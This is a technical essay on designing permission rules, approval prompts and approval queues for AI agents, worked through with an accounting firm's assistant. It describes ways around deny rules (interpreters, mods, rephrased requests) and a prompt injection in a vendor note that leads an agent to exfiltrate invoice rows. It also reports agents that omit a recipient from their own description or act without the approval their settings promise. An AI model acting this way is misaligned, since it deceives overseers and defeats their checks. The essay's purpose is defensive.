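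Its drawback is that an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. To get the Qubes result, the owner would have to rewrite row 3 to exclude work VMs, for instance by tagging the personal VMs and denying copies only to those. Claude Code allows limited exceptions for files. A deny rule for `*.env`, a common ending for files that hold passwords, can be followed by the exception `!sample.env`, so order matters again for these rules.

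An ask rule also overrides an allow rule. If the accounting firm wrote an ask rule for all payments and then an allow rule for small ones, every payment would still need a person's approval. To release the small payments, the firm has to leave "ask" as the default for payments and write only the allow rule.

Gemini CLI instead gives each rule a priority number, and the matching rule with the highest number wins, so an allow rule at priority 200 overrides a deny rule at 100. Administrators' rules always outrank users' rules. Google's documentation gives inconsistent base numbers for the two groups. A table lists 4 for user rules and 5 for administrators' rules, while the worked examples use 3 and 4. The ranking is the same either way, but an owner who relies on such numbers should test what happens when two rules actually conflict.

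Other features can also bypass a deny rule. Qubes OS's *Qrexec* warns that when a rule redirects a request to a different destination, that rule's answer stands even if another rule would have denied a request to the new destination. Claude Code lets users install extensions called mods that can approve tool calls. On a machine without an organization's managed settings or a business login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, so an auditor needs a list of the installed mods as well as the rules.

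### Rules in coding agents

A Claude Code rule names a tool and can restrict how the agent uses it. `Bash(npm test *)` covers one command for running a project's tests with any options; Bash is the program that runs typed commands. `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` covers pages from one site. For tools from an MCP server, the rule contains the names of the server and the tool. If the accounting firm ran its assistant in Claude Code, its settings might include this:

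```json
"permissions": {
  "allow": ["mcp__register__get_*"],
  "deny": ["Bash", "mcp__bank__add_payee"]
}
```

The assistant may call any tool on the firm's register server whose name starts with `get_`. It may not run shell commands or add payees. Payments are on neither the allow list nor the deny list, so in manual mode the user has to approve each one.

The firm can't express its payment rule in this format, because Claude Code allow rules can't limit the arguments of an MCP tool. The owner could allow all payments or none. Anthropic's reason is that one acceptable value doesn't show that the whole call is safe, which is true, but a rule that checked every argument would avoid that problem. The firm can instead use a hook, a program of its own that Claude Code runs before each tool call. The hook checks the payee and the amount, and can refuse the call, require a prompt or skip the prompt.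 Deny and ask rules still apply after a hook approves a call, so a faulty hook can't override the ban on adding payees.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a rule format for shell commands. This example, adapted from OpenAI's *Rules*, makes the user approve commands that read proposed changes on GitHub:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["gh pr view 7888"],
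    not_match = ["gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888"],
)
```

Codex compares the pattern with the command's list of arguments, one item at a time, and the inner brackets mean that either word matches. If several rules match, Codex applies the most restrictive one. The last two lines are tests that Codex checks when it loads the file, so an owner who has misunderstood her rule finds out before it takes effect. The `not_match` line also records a limitation of the rule, which doesn't cover that command because it has an option in the middle, even though the command does the same kind of thing.

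Both agents also split compound commands, which put several actions on one line. Codex splits a line made of plain words and simple connectors, then applies the rules to each part. A rule that allows adding files to a project therefore doesn't also allow a deletion later on the same line. If the line uses more complicated shell features, Codex treats the whole line as a single command to run a script, so a rule for its harmless part won't match.

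### Why a rule on text is weaker than a rule on arguments

These precautions are necessary because a shell command is text, and people can write the same action in many ways. Anthropic calls patterns that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile". For example, a rule meant to restrict a download program to GitHub addresses stops matching if the command puts an option before the address, uses HTTPS instead of HTTP, or stores the address in a variable.

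If an allow rule misses a variation, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, but if a deny rule misses one, the prohibited action may go ahead. Anthropic says that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For a security boundary, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that any command can reach.

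Text-based allow rules can also match too much. A wildcard near the start of a pattern can match options that change what the program does. Claude Code warns about some of these patterns at startup.

An argument with a fixed meaning avoids most of this trouble. When the firm's gate compares the field `payee_account` with the register, either the number is there or it isn't. Gemini CLI can check the arguments of an MCP tool, but it first turns them into one string of text and then applies a pattern. A limit of 200 on a whole-number payment would look something like this:

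```toml
argsPattern = '"amount":(200|1?[0-9]?[0-9])[,}]'
```

The pattern matches numbers from 0 to 200. But it would also match a call with a far larger payment if the call contained another `amount` field deeper inside, perhaps for a fee, with a value in that range. A comparison such as `amount <= 200` on the payment's own field is easier to read and avoids this flaw.

In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) at IBM demonstrate both approaches in a single agent. A check on the wording of the user's request blocked "delete every contact in CRM" (the customer database). When a simulated attacker rephrased the request, it got past that check, and the agent wrote code to delete a database. A later check searched the code for calls to sensitive tools, found one and paused for a person's approval. Some of the wording checks match requests to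 policies by measured similarity, and a language model chooses among the close matches, so they aren't deterministic either. The check on tool calls depends on which tools the code names, and rephrasing the request doesn't change that.

Structure helps only to the extent that each field accepts a narrow range of values. A search tool might have a well-defined `query` argument, but its value is still free text. Shell tools have the same weakness, since their main argument is the command.

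An extreme case is a rule that allows any command of a general interpreter such as Python. The rule seems to name one operation but permits nearly all of them, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives, and that program can read files, delete them or contact a website. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls such rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every shell command, and reports that 43% of active command-line users had them in June 2026. Auto mode ignores these rules while it is on, because they would let commands bypass the model reviewer.

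Deny rules don't fix an allow rule that is too broad. A Claude Code rule that forbids reading a file applies to the agent's own file tools and to shell commands that the software recognizes, but not to a Python program that opens the file itself. Programs that start other programs create the same problem, and Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command. In an accounting office, the equivalent might be a database tool that accepts any query or a spreadsheet tool that runs macros. The firm should allow particular saved queries instead.

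### A policy that looks something up

Many useful rules depend on facts that aren't in the tool call, such as who belongs to a group. Microsoft publishes a sample policy, written in Rego, for an agent that posts to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes Rego as a declarative language for reasoning about structured data. The policy's author states the conditions for each decision, and a policy engine checks which are met.

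The policy receives the tool call with its labels. It fetches the channel's members from the server, removes everyone who may read the message, and stores the rest as `missing`. It then goes through four branches and stops at the first that applies. With the explanations to the user shortened to dots, they are:

```rego
decision := allow("...") if { context_trusted == true }
else := allow("...") if { count(missing) == 0 }
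else := ask(msg) if { count(missing) >= 0 }
else := deny("Denied")
```

In Microsoft's sample call, the message announces that a new model is coming on Friday. Two people may read it, and the agent's context is untrusted.

If the context were trusted, the first branch would allow the message immediately, no matter how many of the channel's members lacked permission to read it. The accounting firm would delete this branch because it has a stricter policy on outgoing data.

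In the untrusted context of the sample call, the result depends on who belongs to the channel. If the channel contains only the two permitted readers, `missing` is empty and the second branch allows the message. If a third person belongs to the channel, `missing` contains that person's name, so the third branch sends the request to the user with a warning that lists the people who would gain access.

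The fourth branch almost never applies, although it looks like a fallback. The number of missing people is always zero or more, so the third condition holds whenever the policy has computed that number.

A failed membership lookup is more serious. If the Teams server is down when the policy requests the list, the result depends on the policy engine. A reader would probably expect a refusal, because the policy's first line sets "deny" as the default. Microsoft's gateway uses an engine called Regorus, and test cases for it on Rust Digger, a site that catalogs software packages, show two modes. In strict mode, a failed function stops the evaluation with an error, so the policy returns no decision and the gate has to treat that as a refusal. In the other mode, the engine ignores the error and continues.

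Continuing would be dangerous here. Rego builds the set of members from the list, so without a list the set should be empty. No member could then be missing, so the second branch would allow the message and give the reason that all channel members may read it. This follows from how Rego handles missing values; Microsoft has not reported such a failure. An empty list from a faulty server would have the same effect in either mode.

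Two small changes fix the problem. The second branch should also require that the channel has at least one member, which is always true of a real channel because the sender belongs to it. In the third branch, `>= 0` should become `> 0`. A failed lookup then matches neither branch and reaches the final deny, unless the context is trusted. The policy also needs a test for messages labeled "public", because that label is a single word and the policy is written for a list of readers.

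When a rule uses a lookup, the decision record has to include the list that the server returned, because otherwise nobody can later work out why the gate allowed a message. The owner should also know who wrote the policy. Microsoft's design allows a tool server to supply a policy along with the tool, which saves the owner work but may let the tool's supplier decide how much checking the tool gets.

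### The bookkeeping rules

Of the accounting firm's 30 daily web lookups, 25 are for the official instructions for a tax form that a client has mentioned. The assistant has been putting whole phrases from the client's mail into the search, but it needs only the form number.

Of the 20 payments, 15 are small bills from suppliers the firm already knows. They come to about €900 on a typical day. The owner writes two rules:

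| Field | Lookup rule | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source | office mail | office mail |
| Destination | one search company | an account in the payee register |
| Operation | search | pay one invoice |
| Form of the data | one number from a list of 64 tax forms, and nothing else | an amount in euros |
| Amount or rate | 30 searches in 24 hours | €200 a payment, €1,000 in 24 hours |
| End date | 31 December | 31 December |

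Both rules override the labels. The owner has decided that the search company may receive a form number. The payment rule accepts an untrusted invoice because the invoice can influence little more than which known supplier gets paid and how much, up to the limit.

The gate also fills in the payment reference, using the firm's customer number from the register. If the assistant could write the reference freely, it could include one client's details in a payment to a supplier.

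A flow that exceeds a limit becomes a request, so a busy day causes extra approvals but no lost payments. To enforce the daily limit, the gate has to reserve each amount before releasing the payment. Otherwise it might check two simultaneous €200 payments against the same earlier total of €800 and allow both, bringing the total to €1,200.

### The worst each rule permits

To judge a rule, the owner can assume that an attacker knows the rule and completely controls the assistant, then estimate how much the attacker could take before anyone noticed.

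The payment rule limits the loss to €1,000 in 24 hours. If the limit applied to calendar days instead, he could spend €1,000 just before midnight and another €1,000 just after. The total also depends on how soon someone looks:

worst loss = daily limit × days until someone notices.

The worst loss is €7,000 if a bookkeeper compares the bank statement with the invoices once a week, and €90,000 if nobody checks for 90 days. An owner who finds €7,000 too much can lower the limit, but checking the statement every day would reduce the worst loss to €1,000 without adding approval requests.

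All of this money would go to registered suppliers, so the attacker profits only if he is one of them or controls one of their accounts. A forged invoice with a new account number fails the rule. The register is therefore the firm's main protection, and a person must approve every new or changed payee.

For the lookup rule, the loss is information. A choice among 64 forms can convey at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Thirty searches a day can convey

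30 × 6 = 180 bits,

leaving aside what someone might learn from their timing. That is enough for about six nine-digit tax numbers, which may be more than the owner expected from a rule that admits nothing but form numbers. To receive them, the attacker would have to see the firm's searches as well as control the assistant. Using the full allowance would also push the ordinary lookups into the approval queue, where people would probably notice them. Without the list, 30 searches of 200 characters each could carry 6,000 characters of client mail.

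If even 180 bits is too much, the firm can download the instructions for all 64 forms every night. The assistant would then read the local copies, so its choice of form would never leave the office.

### Testing the rules

The owner should write the tests before she switches a rule on, and should work out the expected answers from what she wants, not from what the gate returns. For each rule she starts with three cases, the last of which must fail to match:

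| Rule | Request | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | "T-36", a form on the list | allow |
| Lookup | "t 36", the same form typed differently | allow |
| Lookup | "T-36" followed by a client's name | ask |
| Payment | €180 to a registered account, €600 already paid | allow |
| Payment | €200 to a registered account, €800 already paid | allow |
| Payment | €150 to an unregistered account, under a registered supplier's name | ask |

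The second payment case is exactly at both limits, so it catches a rule written with "less than" where the owner meant "at most". The last case catches a gate that compares names instead of account numbers.

A good way to find what the tests miss is to break the rule deliberately and see whether any test fails. If someone deletes the daily limit from the payment rule, all three payment tests still pass, so they don't show that the limit works. The same is true if someone raises the limit for a single payment to €2,000. The owner needs two more tests, one for a €200 payment when €900 has already been paid that day and one for a €201 payment when nothing has been paid. The answer to both should be "ask".

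Jing used this technique, called mutation testing, on his own gate, which had answered all 61 cases in a fixed table correctly. He made 50 altered versions of the gate and ran his tests on each. The tests detected 46 of them. One of the four they missed left `su`, a command for acting as another user, off the list of privileged tools. Another treated file paths differently when a symbolic link was involved. No test covered either situation. These results come from one researcher testing his own system, but an owner could easily leave similar gaps in her own tests.

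He also found that one round of tests had checked nothing. Each case was supposed to include a separate statement of which files the user meant to change, so that the gate could compare it with the command. Someone had copied the file names in those statements from the commands, so the two always matched. The firm would make the same mistake if it built the test register for its payment tests by copying account numbers from the invoices.

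Once the rules pass, the owner can switch them on. This is an ordinary day at the firm afterwards:

| Flow | Per day | Released by labels | Released by pattern rules | Requests left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement sent to the client it concerns | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Web lookup using words from a mail | 30 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Draft payment based on a mailed invoice | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| One-off flows of no regular kind | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
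| Total | 120 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The remaining lookups need words that aren't on the list, and the remaining payments are over the limit or go to new accounts. These and the one-off flows add up to 20 requests, or one every 24 minutes over an eight-hour day.

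## What a request must show the person who decides it

The accounting firm's bookkeepers now have about 20 requests a day to decide, and they will judge most of them by what appears on the screen. The gate used the source, the destination and the labels to return "ask", so it should show them in the request. Coding agents often show only the command that needs approval, and the user has to work out the rest.

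### Prompts that hide the effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or flaws that had not yet caused damage. In 31 reports, one of the causes was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

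In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, edited the file and searched the result. The change itself, "hello" to "replaced" in one file, would have fitted on one line. A short command can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains.

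The 31 reports show that a person can read a prompt, approve it and still not know what she has approved. We can't estimate from them how often prompts mislead people, since few users report a prompt that worked.

### A test of four layouts

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether more information leads to better decisions. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half the requests would have broken a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four layouts:

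| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

One of their scenarios could happen at the accounting firm. A user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a description of the last step looks harmless. The fourth layout quotes the user's restriction at the top and adds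 "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" just above the buttons, with links to the supporting log entries.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth layout than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each layout.

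Each layout had only 20 participants, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. The experiment's setting was also very different from an office where nearly every request is legitimate. The third layout added the instruction and the log together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Other experiments with agents provide little evidence about layout. Yan gave every group the same descriptions of the agent's actions, and Li and colleagues compared two consent interfaces with only 16 people.

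If the firm's bookkeepers behaved like these volunteers, 20 requests a day would take them about 11 minutes with the fourth layout and 5 with the first. If nearly all the requests were legitimate, they would wrongly refuse about three a day with the fourth layout and two with the first. That seems acceptable if they catch more of the harmful ones. At 120 requests a day the fourth layout would take over an hour, which is a good reason to write the pattern rules before improving the prompts.

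### The contents in reading order

No experiment has tested the following items individually, so the main reason to include each one is the mistake that a reviewer would probably make without it.

| Item | Wrong decision if it is missing |
|---|---|
| What data leaves | Approving a file by its name when its contents should stay inside |
| Where the data come from | Releasing a client's figures in the belief that they are the firm's own |
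| To whom, with the exact address or account | Approving the right name at the wrong account |
| Who gains access that they lacked | Assuming that everyone on the list has already seen the data |
| What prompted the flow | Carrying out a stranger's wish as if it were the owner's |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Treating a permanent release as casually as a draft |
| Why no rule settled it | Checking the amount when the account is the problem |
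| The choices | Approving because a refusal would stop the work |

A request should first describe the data by origin and kind, as in "212 invoice rows from the client files", so that the approver knows what she would be releasing. She can learn very little about that from a file name and size such as "Report.csv, 14 KB".

The gate can work out who would gain access in the same way as Microsoft's sample policy. Under that policy, the user sees a message that sending the email "would declassify it to users with IDs", followed by the list of IDs. This information is useful, but few people know their colleagues by ID or use the word "declassify". "Marco would see the quarterly sales figures for the first time" is much clearer. The gate should take Marco's name from the company directory, because the sender of an email chooses the name that appears on it.

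The request should also name the source that each person may not read. In Microsoft's example, the gate holds back Alex's reply to Marco because the agent has read Priya's email too. If the request shows that Priya's email is the only source Marco may not read, Alex knows to check the reply for her sales figures. He can approve it in seconds if it contains nothing from her email. To show this, the gate has to keep a list of the sources as well as the combined label.

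#### What people look at

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then used the answers to design a survey. It drew 115 usable responses, 107 of them from people who went on to the permission questions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| How respondents handle requests | Share |
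|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the named file | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

These answers are self-reported, by volunteers whom the researchers found through contacts and online communities, so people probably read less carefully than they say. Even so, the answers support putting the decisive fact in the request's title, the line a hurried reader is most likely to see, instead of using a generic title such as "Payment request".

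The person deciding also needs to judge whether the action fits the task. In the survey, 67.3% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit, and 63.6% looked more closely at unexpected requests. A bookkeeper can't judge the fit if she has forgotten the task or if a colleague set it. The request should quote the instruction the agent was working on, as the gate recorded it, and then identify any outside content that influenced the flow.

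#### Whether anyone can undo it

Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action. This advice comes mainly from the interviews. One participant relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes, and preferred to do any justified deletions personally. The survey didn't test whether people would use this information in a prompt, although 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files.

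Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the reports with a known outcome involved permanent loss, 29% required substantial work to recover from, and 31% were easy to fix. A leaked secret is a permanent loss even if every file is intact.

Their own file system, YoloFS, handles reversible and irreversible effects separately. It holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, so the user can review what a command actually did. Reading a private key can't be undone, so YoloFS asks first, in a prompt that names the file and the operation. The accounting firm could do the same by letting the assistant save drafts freely and asking before anything leaves the office. If someone can reverse an action, the request should give the method and the deadline, for example "you can cancel until 17:00", because the word "reversible" alone may make people too relaxed.

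#### Why the person is deciding, and what she can choose

The gate can give the reason in one line by naming the rule that came closest to matching and the field that failed. It should also show whether a rule or a model reviewer sent the request to the person.

Approval settings in commercial products don't always do what their names suggest. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five products in May and June 2026. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", the agent created an email draft without asking. Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the call contained a marker showing that no approval was required. An owner who trusts the setting's name will assume that the agent did nothing if no request appears.

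The person deciding a request often needs more options than yes or no. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents commonly look for another way after a refusal, which is helpful if the user objected only to the method. Salerno and colleagues therefore want users to be able to refuse either one action or the whole approach.

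At the accounting firm, a "refuse this payment" button might leave the assistant free to try the same invoice through another tool. A second button could refuse everything based on the email that led to the payment request. The gate would then have to record which email influenced each flow, because an "untrusted" label doesn't identify the email. People also need a way to leave a request undecided while they check something, or they will have to guess.

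### Facts from the gate and text from the agent

A request can contain all eight items and still mislead if the agent wrote them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to his boss. The agent adds a second recipient and leaves that recipient out of its description of the email. The researchers showed 15 language models, acting as automated approvers, either the agent's description or a card that trusted code had built from the actual call. All 15 approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card. One model gave as its reason for approving that "The action matches the user's request exactly", which was true of the description.

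Across all the tests, the models caught 30% of the bad requests when shown descriptions and 98% when shown cards. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests that resembled bad ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Kodathala and colleagues were testing their own design, and no people took part.

In one simulation, the approval card still contained the agent's explanation, collapsed and marked as untrusted, and the simulated approver believed the agent's text whenever it was visible. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time both with this card and with the agent's description alone, but only 5% of the time when the explanation was removed from the card. This shows that accurate facts can't protect a person who reads only the explanation. The simulation can't be used to estimate how common such people are, because it assumes that the approver believes the agent.

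The safest arrangement puts the gate's facts first, in fixed wording, and everything else under the heading "Not verified". The unverified text includes the agent's reasons, model-written summaries, email text, and the names outsiders give to files and to themselves. If a file is called "approved by Ann.pdf", its name must not appear where the reader expects the gate to report an approval. The unverified text should stay closed until the reader opens it. If the owner finds that her staff open the explanation before reading the facts, she should remove the explanation.

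The facts the gate shows can be wrong too. Hossain and colleagues' consequence statements depend on a monitor that tracks which files the agent used to make other files. In a separate test of 120 harmful actions, the monitor flagged 107, missed 7 and marked 6 as unknown. When the harm depended on earlier steps, it caught 69 of 80 actions with a complete record of the agent's activity, but only 51 with a partial one. The volunteers in the layout test saw only correct statements, so nobody knows how often people would notice a false one, though the links to the log give them a way to check.

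If the gate can't establish a fact, the request should show "unknown" where that fact would go, because a reader may take a blank to mean there is nothing to worry about. For `python3 setup.py`, the request should list the effect on files as unknown.

### Showing long data

The gate should never shorten a recipient's address, an account number or an amount. If it shows only the last four digits of an account, the reader can't compare the rest. Kodathala and colleagues' card lists every recipient in its title and checks whether each one is appearing for the first time. For a message to 40 people, the new recipients should come first so the reader doesn't have to search for them.

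The card cuts off long text, displays a warning that it has done so, and provides a control to open the rest. It also replaces invisible characters with a visible marker, because a long blank stretch could push the important part out of view. Showing everything at once would be a poor alternative, because people might well not read it all. In the practitioner survey, 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

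A comparison with the last approved case can save the reviewer a lot of reading. If the assistant sends a monthly report to the same ten people and one address has changed, the request can show the old and new addresses side by side and mark the other nine as unchanged. The comparison needs to include the date of the earlier case and the person or rule that approved it, because that approval may have been a mistake and a match proves only that nothing has changed.

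### One request in two versions

Suppose the assistant wants to pay a stationery supplier, Marlow Paper, for an invoice that came by mail. The amount is within the payment rule's limits, but the account number isn't in the payee register, so the gate returns "ask". A bare request would show this, above a "Yes" and a "No" button:

```json
{
  "tool": "bank.pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "payee_name": "Marlow Paper",
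    "payee_account": "4011896314",
    "amount_cents": 18640,
    "invoice": "MP-2291",
    "note": "Regular monthly stationery invoice"
  }
}
```

A full request for the same payment could look like this:

```text
PAY €186.40 TO AN ACCOUNT THAT IS NOT IN THE REGISTER

What leaves     €186.40 and our customer number
From            Bank, office account
To              Account 40118 96314
                Register has 40118 22071 for Marlow Paper
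Who gains       Holder of 40118 96314, never paid before
Prompted by     Ann, 08:30: "Pay today's supplier invoices"
                Invoice MP-2291, by mail at 09:12, untrusted
                Sender: accounts@marlow-paper.example
                Register: office@marlowpaper.example
Undo            No. Only the recipient can return the money
Why you decide  Payment rule covers registered accounts only
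Last payment    3 September, €172.10, to 40118 22071,
                released by the payment rule
To check        Phone 555 0142 (number from the register)

NOT VERIFIED
[+] Assistant's explanation
[+] Mail and invoice

[Refuse]  [Refuse everything based on this mail]
[Hold while I check]  [Pay once]
```

The bare version contains the new account number, and a bookkeeper who looked it up in the register would find the problem. But nothing in the request gives her a reason to. The name is familiar, the amount is ordinary and the assistant's note is reassuring. She also sees requests for payments over the limit, so she may assume this is another one, check the amount and approve.

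In the full version, the mismatch between the account numbers is enough reason to delay payment. The last payment shows that the firm was using the registered account as recently as September. The sender's address is also suspicious, because it isn't the registered one and its domain (the part after the @) has an extra hyphen. Even a matching address would have proved little, because a thief can forge a sender's address or break into the supplier's mailbox.

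None of this proves fraud, since suppliers do change banks. The bookkeeper should hold the request and phone Marlow Paper on the number from the register, because a forger would have put his own number on the invoice. If the supplier confirms the change, she can update the register and approve the payment, as long as the gate sends exactly the payment it displayed. If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, she can refuse every action that relies on the email, so that the assistant doesn't try to pay the invoice another way.

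## Managing the queue: order, grouping, waiting and expiry

While the bookkeeper phones Marlow Paper, the payment request stays in the queue. The call might take ten minutes, or the supplier might not answer until tomorrow. Meanwhile the assistant has other invoices to deal with, and the facts on the bookkeeper's screen may change before she decides.

### The states of a request

| State | What has happened | What can come next |
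|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has made a tool call | executed, held or refused |
| Held | The gate has stored the call and is waiting for a person | approved, refused or expired |
| Approved | A person has agreed, but the gate has sent nothing yet | executed, held again or expired |
| Executed | The tool has carried out the call | nothing |
| Refused | A rule or a person has rejected the call | nothing |
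| Expired | Time ran out before a decision or before execution | a new proposal |

The gate should store the call in its standard form and send that copy once someone approves it. If the agent had to write the call again, the new version might differ from the one the person saw. The stored requests also have to survive a restart. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a platform where a request can wait for months without keeping the agent running.

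"Approved" and "executed" are separate states because a payment can fail in between. If the connection to the bank breaks just after the gate sends the payment, the gate has no record of whether the bank received it. Sending it again might pay the supplier twice, so the request should go back to a person, who can check the account first.

### What the agent does while it waits

The simplest choice is for the agent to stop until someone decides on its request. This way it does no work based on a guess about the decision, but one unanswered request can hold up a whole morning's invoices. Cloudflare's Code Mode, where the agent writes a small program to call its tools, pauses the program at the call that needs approval. Once someone approves, it runs the program again from the start, taking the results of completed calls from a log. After a long wait, those results may be out of date.

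The agent can also continue with unrelated work, such as the other invoices, but it is hard to tell which work is unrelated. A cash forecast, for example, will be wrong if it counts the Marlow Paper payment as made.

A bolder choice is to give the agent a placeholder result and let it carry on with the same task. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, built a gate that does this. Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and can release an action, refuse it or defer it. How it defers depends on the action:

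- It applies a file change to a copy that only the agent can see.
- It holds back an outgoing message or other change to an outside system, and gives the agent a stand-in result.
- It makes the agent wait if the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a web page.

Waiting can also improve the decision. In one Kairos example, a setup guide leads a coding agent to install a small program that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. The program might be harmless, so Kairos defers the change. When the agent later saves its work, the program tries to send out a private key. Kairos blocks that attempt, and the reviewer now has a good reason to discard the program.

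On the AgentDojo benchmark, a strict version of Kairos that refused every doubtful action completed 42.7% of harmless tasks. The full version completed 85.1%, about the same as an agent with no protection. It let 2.7% of attacks succeed, compared with 47.0% for the unprotected agent. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from waiting, because the strict version also had no reviewer to approve actions.

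Placeholders did more harm on open-ended tasks. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%. Kairos can discard a file change, but it can't remove the placeholder from the agent's conversation, so it has to tell the agent about the refusal, and the agent may not adjust. A payment gate should at least use a truthful placeholder, such as "waiting for approval", so the assistant has no reason to mark the invoice as paid.

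The reviewer in these tests was a language model, which answers in seconds. The prototype can keep only one group of held actions open at a time, and the next action that needs holding forces a decision on the earlier ones. If the reviewer were a person, the agent would often still have to stop at that point and wait for the decision.

#### When nobody is there

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to requests that arrive when no one is available. Its gate refuses the call immediately but keeps it for later review, so the agent knows the action hasn't happened and nobody has to answer a prompt overnight.

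If a person approves the call later, AGATE issues a permission, and the agent must repeat the call in the same session with exactly the same arguments. A repeated payment would probably match because it has few arguments, but a model that rewrites an email will probably change a word or two. A gate that sends its own stored copy avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues leave tests with changed recipients, used-up permissions and repeated calls for future work, so there is little evidence of how well the permissions work in practice.

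The accounting firm could reasonably let the assistant work on other clients' files in separate sessions during the day, and could use refuse-and-keep at night.

### Between approval and execution

A correct decision can still lead to the wrong action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collects 17 security flaws, since fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product did. Cursor, for example, displayed a command without its hidden arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw, for example, would run an approved `script.sh` even if someone had rewritten the file since. Thirteen of the flaws come from OpenClaw, so the collection can't show how common such mistakes are across products.

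#### Tying the approval to one action

European banks have to prevent the same mistake in online payments. When a customer authorizes a payment, the process generates an authentication code. Under Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. Article 4 lets the bank accept each code only once.

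The EU is replacing the directive behind this regulation. Dudkowiak's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026) reports that the Council published the agreed texts in April, before their formal adoption, so anyone building payment software should check which rules now apply. The principle is good for a gate whichever rules apply.

AGATE applies it to all tool calls. It computes a digest, a short fingerprint, from the tool's name and arguments, and attaches the approval to that digest. If one digit of the account number changes, the digest changes too and the approval no longer matches.

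By default, an AGATE approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. For the Marlow Paper payment, this could mean paying €559.20 instead of €186.40. AGATE separately checks for repeated actions and requires a new approval for them, which might catch the second payment, but the firm should set the number of uses to one. AGATE counts a use before it sends the call. If the call fails, the person may have to approve it again, but that is better than a crash leaving a used approval available for a second payment.

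#### Checking again at the last moment

A digest covers only what is in the call. Suppose the bookkeeper approves the payment at 10:00, and at 10:05 a colleague learns that the account belongs to a thief and marks it as blocked in the register. The amount, payee and account number in the call haven't changed, so the digest still matches. The gate has to check the register again before it sends the money.

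Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate makes such a check at commitment, the last point at which software can still prevent the action. It allows the action only if that exact action has a current approval, the facts behind the approval are still true, any earlier steps are complete, and the agent or branch of work still has permission to act.

A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose Ann approves a payment based on version 7 of an invoice record. Someone then corrects the record, creating version 8. Ben approves version 8, then withdraws his approval. A badly designed gate might check separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval names the current version. Ann's approval would pass the first check and Ben's the second, although no valid approval covers the corrected invoice. Santos-Grueiro found this failure only in cases constructed for the tests, but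 a gate that keeps its checks in separate lists could easily have it.

The last check and the action also have to be one indivisible step. In one set of tests, a program checked the approval again just before writing to a ticket system. It caught approvals withdrawn before the check but missed every one withdrawn between the check and the write.

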